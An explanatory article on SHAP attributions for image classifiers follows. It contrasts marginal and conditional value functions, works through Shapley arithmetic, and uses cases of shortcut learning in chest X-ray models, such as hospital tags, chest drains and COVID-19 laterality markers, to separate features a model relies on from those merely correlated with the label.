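# SHAP and image classifiers: telling the pixels a model uses from the pixels that only correlate with a class

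## SHAP maps and the question of what a classifier uses

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing a machine-learning model's output among the parts of its input. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or regions, and the result is usually a coloured overlay in which brighter regions have larger shares of the output. People who build or audit classifiers study these overlays to find out what a classifier uses, and especially whether it uses something it shouldn't.

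An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a number, called a class score, for each class it can assign. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, takes the class score to be the raw score that a network produces before any conversion to probabilities. The example here uses a probability between 0 and 1 because it is easier to follow. Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.9 for pneumonia. The X-ray shows a clouded patch of lung that a radiologist would look at, and a small tag in the corner that the hospital stamps on every X-ray it takes. An attribution map is a picture that gives each of these regions a score for its share in the classifier's output. Suppose both regions get high scores on the map.

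The natural conclusion, that the classifier uses the tag, may well be correct. But it combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and whether the map supports any of them depends on where the shares came from.

### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP's arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For an image, the members are regions, and a coalition is the set of regions left visible while the rest are hidden. The value function, v, defines the classifier's output when only a given coalition is visible. This definition has to specify what fills the hidden regions, because a classifier takes a full grid of pixels and has no input that means "nothing here".

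A region's SHAP value is its average effect on the output when it is added to the other regions in every possible order. For n regions, the value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out region i. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before i, and the right-hand bracket is the change in output when i is added to S.

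With two regions there are only four coalitions, and one can do the whole calculation by hand. Let the values for the X-ray be:

- v(nothing) = 0.1
- v(anatomy) = 0.6
- v(tag) = 0.5
- v(both) = 0.9

Adding the anatomy first raises the output from 0.1 to 0.6, an effect of 0.5. Adding it second raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, an effect of 0.4. Its share is the average, 0.45. The tag adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its share is 0.35.

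The two shares sum to 0.8, the difference between the output on the full image (0.9) and the output with everything hidden (0.1). The shares always sum to this difference, because the steps within any one order add up to v(both) − v(nothing), and so their averages do too. This holds for any value function, even a badly chosen one, so the fact that a map's shares add up is no evidence that the map describes the classifier well.

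Neither share matches the result of a single experiment, either. Hiding the tag on the full X-ray would lower the score by 0.3, not 0.35. Each region adds less to the score when the other is visible, and the formula splits this overlap equally between them.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain predictions. Other researchers had already used Shapley's formula for this purpose. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a base value plus one number per feature, and that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within that form. The shares must add up to the output, absent features must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when a model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. The theorem guarantees that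 there is one right way to divide the output once someone has fixed what it means to hide a feature. It is sometimes misread as a guarantee that SHAP gives the right answer.

Lundberg and Lee defined the value function as the model's expected output given only the visible features. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by drawing the hidden features as though they were independent of the visible ones. The definition is now called conditional SHAP and the approximation marginal SHAP. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, treat the two as answers to different questions.

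Calculating exact SHAP values for every pixel is also impractical, because n features have 2ⁿ coalitions and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input format, has 50,176 pixels. Even a coarse grid of 49 squares has about 563 trillion coalitions. Software therefore groups pixels into regions, samples some of the coalitions, or uses the structure of the network to reduce the computation.

### Reliance, association and transfer

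Someone who sees the tag light up might want to know any of three things.

1. **Reliance.** Does the output depend on these pixels? It does if the output changes when the pixels change and all the others stay fixed.
2. **Association.** Are the pixels statistically dependent on the class label in this dataset?
3. **Transfer.** Would that association hold in other data?

Reliance describes how the classifier behaves, and one could establish it without any labels. Association exists in the data whether or not anyone trains a classifier. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, formalizes association by calling an attribute a correlated with a label y when the probability of y given a differs from the overall probability of y. It adds that a trained model may rely on only some of the correlated attributes. Transfer depends on where people might later use the classifier, so it can't be determined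 from the classifier or the dataset.

The tag example has a real counterpart, and it shows how easily these come apart. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). With rates so far apart, the hospital is itself strongly associated with the label. A rule that looked at no X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

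A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same mixture. It scored 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on images from the NIH alone, which suggests that a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network, which was not represented in its training data.

To find out whether networks really used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When 5% of patients at each site had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on images from those sites and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on images from those sites and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.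 This is good evidence that the network relied on *something* that identifies the hospital.

Zech and colleagues' famous heat map, in which a metal token in the corner of an X-ray glows brightly, came from a network they had trained to name the hospital, not from their pneumonia detector. The map therefore isn't evidence that the pneumonia detector relied on the token, although later papers often describe the token as what that detector had learned to look for. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) does so, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives a similar account. The pneumonia detector may have used the token, or it may have used the general look of the image. Even the hospital network didn't need the token. When Zech and colleagues divided the image into 49 squares, an average of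 about 36 squares were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

A similar mistake is possible with evidence from inside a network. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied networks that cut an image into patches and pass information between them through many small components called attention heads. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, more than twice as much weight as the lungs. When they switched that head off in a classifier for chest disease, the predicted diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favored the corner and in 5.2% of the others, so there was no sign that the extra weight on the corner affected the diagnosis. Switching off three such heads also affected both groups about equally.

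Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the corner text redundantly, so that other components make up for the loss. That's possible, but we would expect the same numbers if the diagnosis didn't depend on the text at all, and I see nothing in the switching-off experiments to favour one explanation over the other.

The attention measurements came from a network trained only on ordinary photographs, so a link between text and disease cannot have produced the head's preference for corners.

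### Confounders and spurious cues

The tag correlates with pneumonia because both depend on the hospital. The hospital determines which tag goes on the X-ray, and the patients it admits determine how common pneumonia is. A common cause of an image feature and the label is called a confounder, and it makes the two correlate even though neither affects the other. Among X-rays from a single hospital, the tag is always the same, so it carries no information about pneumonia.

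Restricting the data to one hospital doesn't remove every confounder. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one stored its images with black and white inverted. Because their pneumonia rates also differed (41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department), the department was a confounder. The researchers noticed the visible differences only after going through the images by hand.

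A spurious cue is a feature, such as the hospital tag, that is associated with the label in the dataset for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists others from medical imaging, including the maker of an MRI scanner, surgeons' pen marks around a mole, and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. Delzer and Bender mention two well-known cases from ordinary photographs, a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner and one that recognised wolves by snow.

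Researchers in this area use terms loosely. Delzer and Bender, for instance, call the cue itself the confounder, whereas this report calls the hospital the confounder and the tag the cue. The meaning of "spurious" varies more. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye and colleagues (2024) give the statistician's definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is a coincidence or the product of an outside variable. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 defined the problem in causal terms. The largest group, 126 papers, focused on correlations that fail to generalise.

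Either of these ideas can apply without the other. Bell and Wang point out that the height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated only because the phase of the moon drives both. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, but it is dependable, and a classifier could use it for years without trouble. The chest drain is the opposite case. Doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the two appear together in hospital archives. This association needs no common cause, since the disease leads to the treatment, but it fails where a diagnosis matters most. Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier which had learned to spot drains might clear a patient who arrives at the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain yet. The same classifier might pass tests at many other hospitals, because their archives contain treated patients too. Whether an association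 transfers therefore depends on the setting in which it will be used.

It is harder to say how much classifiers rely on drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that scored an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, a network that had learned from X-rays and medical text, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. These gaps suggest that classifiers use drains, but patients with and without drains may differ in other visible ways, and the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues examined by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but plainly showed one.

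Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal this. As Delzer and Bender note, the images researchers set aside for testing usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same correlations. A classifier that relies on the tag therefore gets the test images right too.

### Used or not, associated or not

Since reliance and association are separate matters, a region can fall into any of four cases.

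| | Associated with the label | Not associated with the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The output depends on it** | The hospital tag, when the classifier learned from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates and reads the tag | A blank strip beside the body, when the classifier uses its brightness to correct for an over-exposed X-ray |
| **The output does not depend on it** | The shape of a toy block, when every red block is a cube, every blue one is a ball, and the classifier sorts by colour | A speck of dust on the scanner |

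The blank strip is probably the least familiar of these. Its brightness alone doesn't predict who has pneumonia, but it helps the classifier judge how bright the lung should look. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

The top-left cell can contain both good and bad reasons for a decision. The clouded lung belongs there along with the tag, because the output depends on it and it is associated with the label. Unlike the tag's association, the lung's carries over to other hospitals, because pneumonia clouds lungs in all of them. An attribution map that perfectly displayed reliance would highlight both, and the viewer would need medical knowledge to recognize that the tag is a poor basis for a diagnosis.

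The table can also help us work out what kind of map we have. A map that tracked reliance would highlight the top row, and a map that tracked association would highlight the left column. Both would highlight the tag and leave the dust dark, so they would differ only on the blank strip and the shape of the block. We therefore learn little about the method from a demonstration, however striking, in which a map highlights a cue that the classifier uses and that is also associated with the label.

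### When two cues always occur together

If every red toy block is a cube and every blue one is a ball, sorting by colour produces the same groups as sorting by shape, so the groups alone can't show that the classifier sorts by colour.

The dataset alone can't reveal whether a classifier uses colour or shape. Suppose one classifier sorts only by colour, another sorts only by shape, and both label every image in the collection correctly. Any statistic computed from the images, the labels and the classifiers' answers will be the same for both. More images of the same sort won't help, and neither will a held-out test set. A single blue cube would distinguish them, because the colour classifier would put it with the balls and the shape classifier would put it with the cubes.

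Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning in an experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained three types of network on simple figures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested the networks on figures that recombined the cues. The networks could have used any of the cues, but they overwhelmingly used colour. Their answers matched the colour almost 100% of the time. For two of the three network types, answers matched the shape only a third of the time, which is chance level with three classes. Shape made practically no difference to those networks' output, even though it was perfectly associated with the label in training.

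The ranking of cues was the same across ten training runs with different starting weights. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour from the available cues, the networks favoured size, so they could learn the other cues but hadn't needed to. In the experiment with photographs of faces, networks favoured ethnicity over gender and age, but the three cues together didn't account for the networks' performance on images like those in training, so the networks were also using some unlabelled cue. Changing a cue on purpose shows whether a classifier relies on that cue, but not what else it relies on.

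Medical datasets can accidentally resemble the toy blocks. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", because any systematic difference between the two sources correlates perfectly with the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the set-up with 408 positive X-rays, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the two sources.

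The original images alone couldn't establish how much the detector relied on the markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker in the style of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker in the style of the negative source lowered them. They also swapped random patches of the same size, because pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network. These patches had a significantly smaller effect, which is direct evidence that the detector relied on the markers.

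The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on data from other hospitals, so many of the associations they had learned didn't transfer. The remaining performance doesn't prove that they used valid features. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the technician took the X-ray, in both collections. A detector could rely on either and still perform fairly well at other hospitals.

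Like the blue cube and the swapped markers, SHAP tests a classifier on altered images. Each coalition is one such image or a set of them. Suppose the tag and the clouded lung always occur together, and a classifier reads only the tag. If hiding a region removes it and adds nothing, the output is 0.1 whenever the tag is hidden and 0.9 whenever it is visible. The formula then gives the tag 0.8 and the lung 0. For a classifier that reads only the lung, it gives the lung 0.8 and the tag 0. SHAP can therefore distinguish these two classifiers even though their outputs on the dataset are the same.

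Even in this best case, SHAP measures only the model's reliance on a region. The formula doesn't use the labels, so a region's share can't establish that the region is associated with the label, let alone that the association would hold in another hospital. The best case also assumes that hiding a region removes it and adds nothing. But a black square over the tag adds a new object to the picture, and a fill made to fit the visible lung may put the tag back. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". A SHAP map shows at most whether the output depends on these pixels, given particular choices about what replaces the hidden regions and how to average over the altered images.

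## Pixels that correlate with the class but that the classifier ignores

If a classifier sorts the toy blocks by colour alone, a map of what it uses should give their shape no credit. Some SHAP maps would do this, while others would give shape as much credit as colour, and both kinds would apply Shapley's formula correctly. They differ in whether the value function requires the values that replace hidden pixels to be consistent with the visible ones.

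### The marginal and the conditional value function

Let f be the classifier, x the image to explain, and S the coalition of visible pixels. Let X be an image drawn at random from the dataset. The subscript s marks the visible pixels of an image and the subscript h the hidden ones. The two value functions are:

- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xₕ) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

E stands for the average over random images X. To compute the marginal value, one pastes the visible pixels of x over every image in the dataset and averages the classifier's outputs on the composites. To compute the conditional value, one averages the classifier's outputs over only the images whose pixels in S exactly match those of x. No other photograph will match even a few dozen pixels exactly, so researchers have to estimate the conditional value with a second model.

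The marginal version breaks only the link between the visible and hidden pixels. The hidden pixels in each composite come from a single image, so they still fit one another. Both versions would give the same result if the visible pixels carried no information about the hidden ones, but in images they nearly always carry some, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional function and approximated it with the marginal one. They offered a further shortcut that assumes the model is linear and gives each hidden feature its average value. KernelSHAP, their general-purpose method, estimates the shares by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions. Sarpong and Commey note that it uses the marginal function by default. The standard software therefore doesn't compute the quantity in the original definition unless the features are independent.

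### A pixel and its copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example that can be put in terms of images. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black (0) or white (1) equally often, and pixel 2 always has the same value as pixel 1. The classifier returns the value of pixel 1 and never reads pixel 2. When both pixels are white, the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.5 between the two pixels.

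The versions give different values only for the coalition in which pixel 2 is visible and pixel 1 is hidden. Marginal SHAP draws pixel 1 from the whole dataset, where it is white in half the images, so the coalition's value is 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws pixel 1 only from images in which pixel 2 is white. Pixel 1 is white in all of those, so the value is 1.

Under marginal SHAP, pixel 1 adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and pixel 2 adds nothing in either position, so their shares of the credit are 0.5 and 0. Under conditional SHAP, whichever pixel comes first raises the value from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25, even though the classifier never reads pixel 2.

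Pixel 2 gets credit even if it is an imperfect copy of pixel 1. If the two pixels agree in 90% of images, pixel 1 is white with probability 0.9 when pixel 2 is white. Pixel 2 then adds 0.4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.2. Pixel 1 adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so its share is 0.3.

| | Marginal | Conditional, pixels always equal | Conditional, pixels equal 90% of the time |
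|---|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(pixel 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(pixel 2) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of pixel 1** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| **Share of pixel 2** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

In the 90% case, when pixel 1 is white and pixel 2 is black, the same arithmetic gives conditional shares of 0.7 for pixel 1 and −0.2 for pixel 2. A map would then mark pixel 2 as evidence against the class, although changing it would not affect the output.

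A formula from Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows how the misplaced credit grows with the correlation. For a linear model with two features, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the conditional share of an ignored feature is

(ρ/2) × (weight of the feature the model uses) × (value of the ignored feature)

where ρ is the correlation between the two. Pixels that agree 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.8. If we recode black and white as −1 and 1, the classifier's weight on pixel 1 is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2, as before. The credit shrinks in proportion to the correlation and disappears only when the correlation does. On a real photograph, then, we would expect an exact conditional map to put a halo around whatever the classifier reads, because the surrounding pixels resemble it.

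### The dummy axiom

A pixel that the classifier never reads can get half the credit, even though Shapley's theory includes a rule that a member who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to the value function v, not to the classifier f. Under the conditional function, revealing pixel 2 changes v because it also reveals the value of pixel 1.

The dummy axiom, a stricter rule about the classifier itself, gives a feature a share of zero if changing that feature never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Chen and colleagues credit the axiom to Sundararajan and Najmi. Marginal SHAP satisfies it, so if an exactly computed marginal map gives a region a nonzero share, the classifier's output must depend on that region for at least some inputs. We can't infer this from a conditional map, because conditional SHAP doesn't satisfy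 the axiom.

Even with marginal SHAP, a region with shares of zero on one map isn't necessarily one that the classifier ignores in general. In a linear model, a feature's marginal share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value, so a pixel of exactly average brightness gets a share of zero however heavily the classifier weights it. Janzing and colleagues think this is correct, because the shares are meant to explain why this output differs from the average output, and a pixel with its average value contributes nothing to that difference.

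### The argument from intervention

Janzing and colleagues don't defend marginal SHAP as a convenient approximation. They argue that it was the right quantity all along. Their argument has the following steps:

1. The task is to say how far each input is responsible for the difference between this output and the average output.
2. The inputs of a classifier are causes of its output. Pneumonia causes the cloud on the X-ray, but inside the computer the pixels determine the score.
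3. To measure the effect of a cause, one has to set it to a value and see what follows. Observing that it has that value isn't enough.
4. Setting some of a classifier's inputs leaves its other inputs unaffected.
5. So the hidden inputs should keep their ordinary distribution, whatever the visible ones are. That is the marginal value function.

Step 3 relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a variable's value and setting it, which he writes as do(X = x). An X-ray with the tag of a hospital that has many pneumonia patients is more likely than usual to show a clouded lung, but pasting that tag onto a random X-ray doesn't make a clouded lung more likely. Conditional SHAP computes what we should expect when we see the tag, while marginal SHAP computes what happens when we paste it on.

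Step 4 would often be false of the objects in the picture. A doctor who changed one thing about a patient might well change others. Janzing and colleagues therefore separate the true properties of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm, and intervene only on the numbers. The practical advantage is that nobody needs to know how the properties affect one another.

It follows that attempts to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation make it worse, and Janzing and colleagues criticise several by name. They also tested linear models, including one with zero weights on some features and one with smartphone motion data. The marginal shares came much closer than the conditional ones to the "true" contributions. But they had defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its deviation from the mean, which is the marginal share of a linear model. Someone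 who rejected marginal SHAP would also reject that definition, so the experiments show how much the two methods can differ, but not which is correct.

If the question is which pixels a classifier relies on, steps 2 to 4 are hard to dispute, because they amount to the definition of reliance. People have disagreed about whether step 1 is the right task and about what classifiers do with the composites.

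### Images that could not occur

To calculate the value of a white pixel 2 alone, marginal SHAP has to run the classifier on an image with a black pixel 1 and a white pixel 2. If the pixels are always equal, no such image exists. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that takes a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. Marginal SHAP would test this model on children with licences.

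*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection most forcefully. It shows a handwritten digit next to composites that combine some of its pixels with the remaining pixels from other digits, and the composites don't look like digits. A network trained on digits hasn't learned about such images, so its outputs on them could be almost anything, and marginal SHAP averages over those outputs to compute each pixel's share.

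Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 features per example. In 99% of the examples, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector built from random decision trees identified these outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if the first five features didn't get the five largest shares. Marginal SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP was wrong far less often. The detector's outputs showed that combining readings of 0 with readings of 1 had created new outliers, so the detector flagged composites made from normal examples.

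The experiment shows that composites can distort marginal shares, but the expected answer may not be the right one for a question about reliance. The first five features are unusual only because they disagree with the other fifteen, and a detector must use features from both groups to detect that disagreement. Which five features are unusual is a fact about how the data arose, and conditional SHAP is better at recovering facts of that kind.

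Rozenfeld regards the composites as a practical problem that people can often at least partly fix, and attributes it to sparse data or to a model's poor behaviour outside its training data. For images, the fix would be a better fill for the hidden pixels, but a fill that fits the visible pixels too well turns marginal SHAP back into conditional SHAP.

### Classifiers that agree on every real image

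Frye and colleagues also argue that marginal SHAP can give different explanations of two models that behave identically on the data. Conditional SHAP averages outputs only over inputs that could occur, so two models that agree on all of those inputs have the same conditional shares.

They demonstrated this with census records and a network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained the network further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original on 98.5% of the data. The marginal share of sex fell to zero, but the conditional shares hardly changed.

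The zero is misleading for someone investigating discrimination, because nearly everyone gets the same decision as before and the other entries presumably reveal a person's sex well enough. Still, it correctly shows that editing the entry for sex doesn't change the network's output.

We usually want to distinguish the pixels an image classifier uses from those that only correlate with them, and conditional SHAP does not do this. Because the colour classifier and the shape classifier give the same output for every block in the collection, conditional SHAP must give them the same map, with the credit split equally between colour and shape. Similarly, if the tag and the clouded lung always occur together in the X-rays and share a credit of 0.8, conditional SHAP gives each 0.4, whether the classifier uses only the tag, only the lung or both. If the classifier uses only one of them, marginal SHAP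 gives that one the whole 0.8, provided that the classifier behaves sensibly on an X-ray with one and not the other.

As a classifier improves, its conditional SHAP values come closer to describing the data. Frye and colleagues show that if a model's output equals the true probability of the class given the whole image, the conditional value of a set of visible pixels equals the true probability of the class given those pixels alone. The SHAP values then measure how well each pixel predicts the label, not how much the model relies on it.

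They checked this on survey data, with a model that used the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of questions and divided up the gains in accuracy with Shapley's formula. The result matched the original model's conditional shares, averaged over the data. This is good evidence that conditional shares show which features are informative. It also means that one could have got much the same shares without ever querying the model they supposedly explain.

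### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues proposed that marginal SHAP is "true to the model", that conditional SHAP is "true to the data", and that the choice between them depends on the application. They illustrated this with three experiments on linear models.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used health records of 25,535 people from an American national survey to predict who would die within five years. The model received age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, marginal SHAP gave it zero credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the shares of the other features. As with the copied pixel, conditional SHAP credited a feature the model didn't use.

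In another experiment, Chen and colleagues considered people who want to know what to change after a bank refuses them a loan. They trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and moved up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal SHAP value in a linear model is exactly the amount by which the output changes when that feature moves to its average. The experiment is more useful as an illustration of why the choice of ranking matters, because an applicant who followed the conditional ranking would put effort into changing features that the bank's model barely uses.

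For the opposite case, they took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the levels of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a type of regression that gives most features a weight of zero and tends to keep only a few from any correlated group. It can easily keep a gene that is only correlated with one of the 40. Marginal SHAP credits the genes the model uses, while conditional SHAP spreads the credit over correlated genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40.

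A biologist can also get this benefit by applying marginal SHAP to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Chen and colleagues found that this did about as well as conditional SHAP. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop.

Both versions of SHAP have their uses, but they aren't equally suitable for auditing an image classifier. Interventional SHAP suits someone who wants to know whether a network uses the hospital tag, because that is a question about the model. Conditional SHAP suits a researcher who wants to learn which parts of a scan carry information about a disease and cares little which of them this network uses. Even then, it will credit the tag along with the lung, since the tag is informative too.

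Readers of a published map often can't tell which version it shows. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey cites Sundararajan and Najmi, who counted four different quantities called Shapley values in model explanation, and endorses the advice that every paper should say which one it computes. The quantities are easy to confuse. The survey itself describes Frye and colleagues' method as the marginal quantity restricted to realistic completions, but the formula in Frye and colleagues' paper is the ordinary conditional expectation.

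### Looking for proxies

Crediting unused features can help detect when a model depends on a sensitive attribute, such as race, that it never receives. The model may do so through a proxy, meaning another feature from which the attribute can be inferred. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the attribute to the features to explain and computing its conditional share, though they concede that ordinary correlation analysis can also identify proxies.

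One could also compute a conditional share for the hospital, which isn't an input to a chest X-ray classifier. But a large share would be difficult to interpret. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital, even a perfect classifier that looked only at lungs would give that hospital's patients higher scores on average. Knowing the hospital would then help predict the scores, so the hospital would receive a conditional share even though the classifier used no shortcut.

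*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a related test that trains a second model to guess a person's protected attribute from the SHAP values of the first model's decisions. If the guesses are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently, even when both groups get favourable decisions at the same rate. This makes sense under Ferrara's standard of fairness, which rules out both direct and indirect dependence on the attribute. As a test for shortcuts in X-rays, it would have the same weakness as the conditional share of the hospital. High shares for clouded lungs would help to identify the hospital with more pneumonia, so the second model could guess the hospital better than chance even if the classifier used only the signs of disease.

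### Causal Shapley values

Some researchers think both versions go wrong by ignoring how features affect one another in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, consider a model that takes season and temperature as inputs to predict bicycle rentals but uses only the temperature. Marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for a winter day and an autumn day that both reach 13 degrees. The explanation leaves out that 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn, and that the season partly causes the temperature.

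Their alternative uses the value function

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ]

This looks like Janzing and colleagues' formula, but here the intervention is on the real-world variable, not on the model's input. Setting the season to winter changes the temperature, but not the reverse. A feature can therefore get credit both for its direct effect on the output and for its indirect effect through other features that the model uses, whereas marginal SHAP includes only direct effects.

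Heskes and colleagues compared the versions of SHAP on a model that ignores feature 1 (x₁) and returns β times feature 2 (x₂). Both features have a mean of 0, and for any given x₁, the average of x₂ is αx₁. The table shows the share of the prediction that each version attributes to x₁ under four explanations of the correlation between the features.

| Why the features correlate | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
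|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 affects feature 2 | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
| Feature 2 affects feature 1 | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

Conditional SHAP can't distinguish the four situations because the correlation is the same in all of them. When a common cause such as the hospital links a tag to a clouded lung, causal SHAP and marginal SHAP both assign zero to a region the classifier ignores.

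In the chest drain example, causal SHAP would give the collapsed lung some credit even if the classifier reads only the drain, because the collapsed lung is the reason for the drain. That may reasonably explain how the patient came to have a high score, but it would badly mislead anyone who took the highlighted lung as a sign that the classifier could recognise the disease before treatment. Causal SHAP also needs at least a partial diagram of what affects what, which would be very hard to draw for the pixels of a photograph.

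Rozenfeld uses the same framework to criticise conditional SHAP. For two features, the conditional shares are the average of two sets of causal shares, one computed as if feature 1 affected feature 2 and the other as if feature 2 affected feature 1. In the copied-pixel example, the first assumption gives the full 0.5 to pixel 1 and the second gives it to pixel 2, so each pixel's conditional share is 0.25. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation in both directions, and that people should avoid it when features are correlated.

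This is a strong objection to treating conditional shares as effects. It doesn't rule out using them to describe how much each pixel helps predict the score, since that isn't a causal claim.

### Equally accurate networks with different maps

Even with marginal SHAP, correlated pixels make it hard to tell errors in the maps from legitimate differences between networks. When several pixels carry the same information, a network can reach the same accuracy by using any of them. Two networks trained on the same images may therefore rely on different pixels, in which case their maps should differ.

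Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, studied the problem with artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 460 grid cells. They defined the correct output as a sum of 460 functions, one per cell, so they knew every cell's true contribution. They made nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlations between cells. For each combination of version and one of four sample sizes, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks.

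Stronger correlations made the agreement between the SHAP maps and the true contributions much more variable, but did not reduce it on average. Some maps matched the true contributions closely and others poorly, and maps from different networks in the same group likewise disagreed with one another. With a million training examples, far more than most medical image collections contain, the maps were nearly perfect at every level of correlation.

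Krell and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to the networks, not to SHAP. Part of their evidence is that each map's score for predicting its own network's behaviour stayed about the same as the correlations grew. Grouping neighbouring cells into two-by-two blocks also brought the maps substantially closer to the truth, which suggests that the networks differed largely in which of several near-identical neighbours they used. Running SHAP on the blocks gave almost the same result as running it on single cells and adding up the shares, which they take as a sign that the correlations hadn't corrupted the shares.

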